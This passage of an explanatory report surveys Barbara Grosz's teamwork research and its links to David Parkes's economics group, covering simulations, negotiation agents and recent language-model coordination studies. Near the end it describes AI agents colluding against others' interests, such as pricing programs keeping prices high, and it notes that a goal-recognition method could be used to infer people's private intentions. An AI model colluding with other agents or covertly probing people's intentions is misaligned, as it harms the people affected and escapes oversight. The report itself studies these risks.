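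They then tested the method with 18 students in six teams of three, who updated long news summaries over four rounds of editing. The summaries covered Brexit, the attempted coup in Turkey and the 2016 US primaries. In each 12-minute session, two students added news about their own part of the story, and a general editor added what they had missed and kept the summary consistent. Every team worked under three conditions, one for each story, in which the program highlighted either all of the other members' changes, up to five chosen at random, or up to five chosen by the network.

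Showing students fewer changes led them to add more new information and report a lower workload, whether the program chose the changes at random or with the network. Summaries from the network condition contained fewer contradictions and repetitions than those from the random condition. Amir and colleagues found no difference in quality between the network's choice and showing everything, though six teams are too few to rule out a modest difference.

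The students could not talk to each other or edit at the same time, which made the comparison fair but the task less like real teamwork. The experiment also involved writers, so it supports the general approach more than the method's use in caring for sick children, where a missed change could do much more harm.

### Negotiating with people

Agents must also deal with people who do not share their goal. Colored Trails suits this case too, because players often lack the chips they need and can trade for them. In a typical negotiation game, one player proposes an exchange and the other accepts or rejects it. The designer can vary the board, the chips and how much each player's score depends on the other's.

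Game theorists predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trade would give the proposer 60 points and the responder 5, and another would give them 40 and 25. A responder who cares only about points would accept either, so in equilibrium the proposer offers the first. But if people accept the first offer only half the time and the second nine times in ten, the proposer averages 30 points from the first and 36 from the second, so the more generous offer is better for both players.

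In a 2010 study with Kraus, Avi Pfeffer and Stuart Shieber, Gal and Grosz built agents that modeled people's altruism and selfishness. Gal and Grosz later reported that these traits affected which offers people would accept, and that agents that modeled them did better than agents playing equilibrium strategies. The study shows that an agent can do worse by assuming that the person it is dealing with wants only points. This is consistent with game theory, which can include a concern for fairness in a player's payoffs.

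### A different Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Grosz proposed an alternative in her 2012 article *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* She asked whether a computer could work on a team, over a long period and in changing conditions, without its human teammates noticing that it was not human. To pass, the computer would need to know when to help, when to interrupt and what information to share, as well as how to hold a conversation.

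A teammate with those abilities could also do harm. In their 2022 essay, Gal and Grosz set out three ethical demands:

- Designers should involve the full range of people whom an agent will work with or affect, from the first interviews to the final tests. For a hospital system, that includes patients as well as doctors and nurses.
- Designers should avoid deception and exploitation, and should disclose any deceptive strategy an agent uses. They singled out negotiating agents that improve only their own side's result.
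- Researchers and companies should prevent harmful uses that nobody planned. A program that encourages volunteers to keep classifying galaxies could also keep tired drivers on the road for a ride-sharing company.

The second demand limits how anyone could use a machine that passed Grosz's test. Hiding that it is a machine might be acceptable in an experiment that people had agreed to, but in an ordinary workplace it would be the kind of deception that she and Gal wanted designers to disclose.

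They also acknowledged that laboratory successes had not yet led to systems deployed on a large scale. Language models have since removed one obstacle, because an agent can now discuss almost any task without a programmer first listing the recipes for it. But Davidson and colleagues found with their mazes that being able to discuss a task is different from doing it well with a partner.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, studied how an agent should respond to unclear requests. Their agent, which used GPT-4, helped a person collect gems from behind locked doors. One version had instructions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. It checked each request against these principles, filled in missing details, and asked for clarification if the request was ambiguous,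 impossible or irrelevant. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" when two red doors blocked the way, and this version fetched two keys while the version without the principles fetched one.

The version with the principles chose the correct actions 95 per cent of the time over 55 prepared requests, against 75 per cent for the other version. The lead author alone scored the answers, and the prompt included 14 worked examples for this game, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. The agent decided whether to ask based on the type of request, whereas the 2009 rule weighed the value of an answer against the burden of interrupting.

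In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four kinds of puzzle in which the partners had different information, tools or roles. Across 100 conversations of each kind, the pairs succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 80 per cent for finding the differences between two scenes but only 34 per cent for describing abstract symbols to a partner who could not see them.

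The clearest difference between unsuccessful and successful conversations was how often agents failed to use feedback, which happened in 78.5 per cent of the unsuccessful ones and 21.5 per cent of the successful ones. Some agents resubmitted an answer after learning that it was wrong. In another case, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, and both agents decided the tool was wrong. Agents also sometimes gave in to a partner when their own view was correct. When a step failed, these agents often didn't look for another way to do it, which SharedPlans requires partners to do.

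Hernandez and Wilson then added six instructions to the agents' prompts, including instructions to change strategy after two failures and to confirm a shared understanding before going on. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose to 70.5 per cent. The rate rose on all four puzzles, though none of the individual gains was statistically significant.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The experiments also did not test Grosz's question of whether an agent can stay useful to a human team for months as its members change their plans. *PARLEY* paired a model with a copy of itself for at most 30 turns, and the gem-collecting agent answered single requests.

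## Team loyalty, incentives and the links between Grosz's group and EconCS

A student who works for a university's computer support team has agreed to upgrade an operating system this afternoon. A friend then offers her a ticket to a lecture by a Nobel laureate at the same time. If the computer were her own, she would only need to weigh the lecture against the trouble of doing the upgrade later. As a member of a team, she also has to consider how her colleagues will react if she goes to the lecture and what she will lose later as a result.

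*Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) used this case to introduce intention reconciliation, an agent's decision between a commitment to its team and a conflicting opportunity. SharedPlans rules out holding both intentions but doesn't specify which one the agent should drop. To study this choice, Grosz and her colleagues assumed that each agent tries to maximize its own outcome, which is also the usual starting assumption in Parkes's field.

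### A simulated team with outside offers

They built a simulator called SPIRE. In its basic setting, 12 agents share 400 tasks a week for 52 weeks, and each task is worth 5 to 100 points. Once a scheduler has assigned the week's tasks, randomly chosen agents receive 250 to 350 outside offers. Each offer is worth 100 to 195 points and clashes with one of the agent's tasks. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on the task. Another agent takes over the task if one is free, and otherwise nobody does it. Either way, the team bears a cost, which its members split equally.

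A social-commitment policy discourages defaulting by tying an agent's future work to its past reliability. Each default lowers the agent's rank by one point if a replacement was available and by five if not, and defaults count for less over time. Every week the scheduler assigns each agent ten tasks in order of rank, giving the highest-ranked agents the best-paid tasks, and assigns the rest at random.

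An agent with a task worth *v* and an offer worth *w* defaults when

*w* − *C*/*n* − *v* > *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

The left side is the agent's immediate gain, where *C* is the cost to the team and *n* is the number of members. On the right, *L* is the income the agent expects to lose next week through a lower rank, *k* is the number of weeks left, and δ, set at 0.8, discounts later weeks because the estimate becomes less reliable. With 12 agents, *C* is about 109 points if there is a replacement. If there is none, *C* rises by four times the value of the task.

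Suppose the task is worth 50 points, the offer is worth 120, and the agent expects to lose 20 points next week. If a replacement is available, the agent's share of the cost is about 9 points, so it gains 120 − 9 − 50 = 61 points now by defaulting.

- With 40 weeks left, the sum in brackets is about 4. The expected loss is 80 points, so the agent keeps its commitment.
- With two weeks left, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The expected loss is only 29 points, so the agent defaults.

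Reputation deters an agent from defaulting only if the agent expects to need it. In the second case, the agent would default even with no replacement. Its share of the loss would rise to 26 points, but it would still gain 44.

Without the policy, the simulated agents defaulted more than 90 per cent of the time. The team earned about −2.7 on a scale where 1 is what it would have earned from its tasks with no defaults. Individual members also lost money, even counting their outside income, because each considered its share of the cost of its own default but not what the others' defaults would cost it. But when the scheduler assigned ten or more tasks per agent by rank, members earned slightly more than if they had all done their assigned tasks.

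Defaults rose as the number of tasks in each hour increased, until every agent was busy all the time. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer defaults because replacements would be harder to find. With more tasks available, the ones assigned by rank were closer to each other in value, so an agent lost less by having a low rank, and the policy became weaker.

In those teams, every agent made decisions in the same way. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000), in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, mixed two types of agent in teams of 60, one with a δ of 0.8 and the other with a δ of 0.95. When the collaboration has no fixed end, the lower δ multiplies next week's expected loss by 4 and the higher δ multiplies it by 19. The agents with the lower δ gave less weight to the future, defaulted more and earned more. Their income rose further when the team had more loyal agents,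 a free-rider problem that arose because the loyal agents kept the team's costs low.

A milder version appeared when only some agents used "brownie points", a measure of an agent's own sense of being a responsible partner. Agents without them earned slightly more when outside offers were plentiful. But when there was only one offer for every ten tasks and 11 out of 12 agents used brownie points, agents without them earned less, 0.935 on the normalized scale compared with 0.950 for the others. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) then compared two kinds of norm. Free riding occurred under both, but the less responsible agents gained very little by it.

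Sullivan and colleagues advised designers to give agents nearly equal levels of responsibility to the group. They also found that group income rose with the share of agents that valued the future highly, but they counted only income from the team's own tasks. When outside income is included, members of a team with only the less loyal type earned more than members of a team with only the more loyal type, who turned down even very good offers. The simulations therefore support giving agents enough loyalty to keep the team from collapsing, but not the maximum.

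### An auction inside a team

SPIRE starts with a team that already exists. Hunsberger and Grosz (2000), in *A Combinatorial Auction for Collaborative Planning*, studied the earlier decision of whether self-interested agents should commit to a group activity. They proposed an auction for roles, where a role is a set of subtasks that one agent must do. Agents can bid on several roles together and can attach conditions about when they will do the work. The group then looks for a set of bids that covers all the roles and has compatible timing conditions.

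Suppose a band needs people to drive the van, load it and run the sound. Ann asks 60 points to drive and 50 to load, but only 80 to do both, since she will be at the van anyway. Bob asks 40 to load, and Carol asks 70 to run the sound. If the band filled each role separately, it would choose Ann, Bob and Carol for a total of 170. Accepting Ann's combined bid lowers the total to 150. The band should go ahead if the concert is worth 200 points to it, but not if it is worth 140. If Ann can't leave before five and Carol needs the equipment by four, their bids can't win together.

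Hunsberger and Grosz presented this work in July 2000, a year before Parkes came to Harvard, so his arrival cannot explain her group's interest in auctions. The auction finds the best division of work only if the bids are honest, the problem mechanism design addresses.

Rauenbusch and Grosz took the economic approach further. They treated a team's decisions about which recipe to use and who does what as a search for the best option, within the limits that SharedPlans sets on beliefs and intentions. In their model, a team gives up a complex task if that is in its economic interest.

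### Changing the rules instead

A mechanism designer would look at who pays for a default. In the SPIRE example with a replacement, a default costs the team 109 points, but the defaulting agent pays only 9 of them. Suppose the rules instead charged the agent for all the harm it did to the others. The others would bear the cost of 109 points, but the replacement would earn 50 for the task, so the charge would be 59. The agent would default, because it would get 120 − 59 = 61 points by defaulting and 50 by staying. It would be 11 points better off, and nobody else would be worse off. With no replacement, the charge would be 309 points, and the agent would stay.

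With these numbers, SPIRE's policy prevents a default with 40 weeks left that would leave the members better off in total, and permits one with two weeks left that loses the team 309 points. The charge also works without anyone else knowing what the lecture is worth to the student, because she compares that value with the charge herself.

The same principle underlies the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the value that the next-highest bidder would have got from the item. Its general form is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss it causes the others. Parkes has worked on versions of this mechanism that need no trusted center to do the calculations. One builds on DPOP, an algorithm that lets agents solve a scheduling or allocation problem by exchanging messages. Parkes, Adrian Petcu and Boi Faltings adapted it to give self-interested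 agents a reason to follow it faithfully.

Rachel Greenstadt, Grosz and Michael Smith modified the same algorithm in 2007, but to protect the private information in its messages. An agent might refuse to cooperate with such a system because it can gain by cheating or because cooperating would reveal private information. Each group worked on one of these obstacles, and they did not collaborate on either paper.

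Mechanism design assumes that someone can observe a default, put a price on the harm and collect the payment. It usually also assumes that agents respond to payments and do not collude. It works poorly when nobody knows how much harm a missed backup will do, or when the right charge is more than an agent can pay. It also gives agents no reason to help beyond what the rules require.

SharedPlans accounts for such help, but only because it assumes that partners already intend each other to succeed. A designer can build that intention into their own agent but not into somebody else's. Social-commitment policies were meant for this more difficult case. They change what a selfish agent stands to gain, which makes them closer to Parkes's approach than the rest of Grosz's work is. Grosz and her colleagues tested the policies by simulation and did not prove that loyalty was each agent's best strategy.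 In mixed teams, it sometimes was not.

### People in common

The two groups worked in the same department for more than two decades. Parkes (2026) and Grosz each list their students and postdoctoral researchers in their CVs. The EconCS Group's web page *People*, from about 2020, lists the members of Parkes's group.

| Person | Link to Grosz | Link to Parkes or EconCS |
|---|---|---|
| David Krych | Co-advised his 2002 undergraduate thesis | Parkes co-advised the same thesis |
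| Timothy Rauenbusch | Doctoral advisor | Parkes on his committee, 2004 |
| Philip Hendrix | Doctoral advisor | Parkes on his committee, 2009 |
| Ece Kamar | Doctoral advisor | Parkes on her committee, 2010 |
| Ofra Amir | Doctoral advisor | Parkes on her committee, 2016 |
| Fei Fang | Postdoc, 2016–17 | Postdoc, 2016–17 |
| Sarah Keren | Postdoc from 2018 | Postdoc, 2018–21 |
| Edith Law | Co-author of two papers in 2013 | Former EconCS postdoc |
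| Lily Hu | Co-author of a 2019 article on teaching ethics | EconCS doctoral student of Yiling Chen |
| Milind Tambe | Co-author of a 2007 paper | EconCS faculty member |

Krych's thesis is the earliest clear case of joint work. He wrote *The Appeal of Randomness* in Parkes's first academic year at Harvard. It introduced a social-commitment policy based on probability. The following year, he worked with Parkes on equilibria in combinatorial exchanges, which are markets where people can both buy and sell bundles of goods.

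Parkes served on the committees of four of the eight doctoral students of Grosz who finished after he arrived. He therefore knew her group's research well, though examining a thesis does not necessarily mean contributing to it. Grosz's own partial list of committees includes none of his doctoral students.

The two postdocs also differ. Parkes's CV lists Keren's three-year position as joint with Grosz and Jeffrey Rosenschein, and the position led to a paper by both professors. The CV lists no joint mentor for Fang, who later published with Parkes on pricing for ride-sharing platforms. Grosz's CV lists no paper with Fang.

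The *People* page and a later list from the EconCS Group include Tambe among the faculty, but not Grosz. Tambe taught tutorials on collaborative multi-agent systems with Grosz and Charles Ortiz in 2002 and 2004, and his STEAM system drew partly on SharedPlans. At Harvard, he and Parkes have co-advised a doctoral student and written papers together. His arrival gave EconCS a specialist in the kind of teamwork that Grosz studied.

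Parkes also taught the subject in *CompSci 285*, his graduate seminar on multi-agent systems at Harvard in fall 2013. The course page lists "collaborative plans" among its topics, alongside auctions and mechanism design. The seminar focused particularly on ways to coordinate agents and promote cooperation. In November 2016, he gave a guest lecture on economic reasoning and AI in CS 108, a course on the design and ethics of intelligent systems. His CV doesn't name the course's teacher and Grosz's CV doesn't mention the course, so the lecture is not firm evidence of a link.

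Grosz's and Parkes's CVs and the EconCS pages list no shared seminar series. Parkes co-organized events at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute in 2004, 2006 and 2009, including a seminar on cooperation and the design of human systems, while Grosz was the institute's dean of science and then its dean. He also served on the first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2015–16, when she chaired the study's standing committee. These roles put them in the same institutions but do not show that they did research together.

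### The 2020 joint paper

The only paper with Parkes on Grosz's publication list is *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (2020), by Keren, Haifeng Xu, Kofi Kwapong, Parkes and Grosz. It involves two agents. The actor has a goal but knows only part of its surroundings. The recognizer knows the surroundings fully and tries to work out the actor's goal as early as possible. Before the actor sets off, the recognizer can give it some true information.

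Suppose a delivery robot is heading for either the east wing or the west wing of a hospital. It knows that a central corridor leads to both, but not whether the side corridors are clear, so it takes the central one. The recognizer can't tell where the robot is going until it turns at the far end. If the recognizer tells the robot that both side corridors are clear and shorter, its first move will reveal its destination. But if the robot already planned to use a side corridor, telling it about a shortcut in the central one could hide its goal for longer.

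More information can therefore make an agent's goal harder to recognize, so the recognizer can't simply reveal everything. It has to choose which facts to reveal, and with 20 facts there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or just over a million. Keren and her co-authors developed a way to discard many sets without examining each one. On standard planning problems, their method found facts that made goals easier to recognize, and discarding sets made the search more efficient.

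The paper combines interests from both groups. Since the 1970s, Grosz had studied how a listener infers a speaker's purpose. Researchers in Parkes's field typically change an agent's circumstances so that its own choices produce a result the designer wants, though here the designer changes what the agent knows rather than what it pays.

The recognizer does not have to share the actor's goal. A helpful assistant could use the method to learn a person's needs sooner, but someone hostile could use it to learn what the person would rather keep private. Telling people selected facts to infer their intentions would also resemble the undisclosed strategies that Gal and Grosz later warned against.

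### Later coordination research at EconCS

EconCS researchers have continued to work on agents with a common goal. Grosz did not co-write the three works below, and their similar subject alone does not show that they drew on her theory.

*Too Many Cooks* (2020), by Rose Wang, Sarah Wu, Parkes, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others, is the closest to Grosz's work. Its agents prepare meals in a simulated kitchen and have to divide up the steps without communicating. Each agent watches the others move and infers which steps would explain their movements. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be fetching a tomato or a plate, and would step towards the tomato with probability 0.8 if fetching the tomato and 0.2 if fetching the plate. After one such step, the probability that the partner is fetching the tomato is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so the agent can leave the tomato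 to the partner or help with it.

These agents did better than the alternatives when they worked with copies of themselves, and could also work with unfamiliar partners. Their guesses about what others intended resembled those of human observers. Kamar and Grosz's recipe trees used similar probabilities, but for partners who had already agreed to work together. The kitchen agents coordinate without any agreement, and their results show that partners can divide some tasks well with much less than the 1996 model requires, at least when they can see each other's every move and already share a goal.

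An agent that learns by imitating people tends to miss how much they vary. In the 2025 paper *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Rakshit Trivedi, Kartik Sharma and Parkes had their agent generate a short verbal description of what it was about to do, similar to a person's inner speech, and choose its actions partly on that basis. A designer can then steer the agent by changing the description. Like an intention, the description guides the agent's later actions, but it does not commit the agent to a partner's success.

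Parkes also co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a 44-author report led by Lewis Hammond. It divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate against the interests of others. Grosz's work mostly concerns miscoordination, and mechanism design mostly concerns conflict. Collusion is a problem for both approaches. Pricing programs that help each other keep prices high might count as excellent collaborators under SharedPlans, and an auction that rewards honesty from separate bidders can fail when the bidders act as a team.
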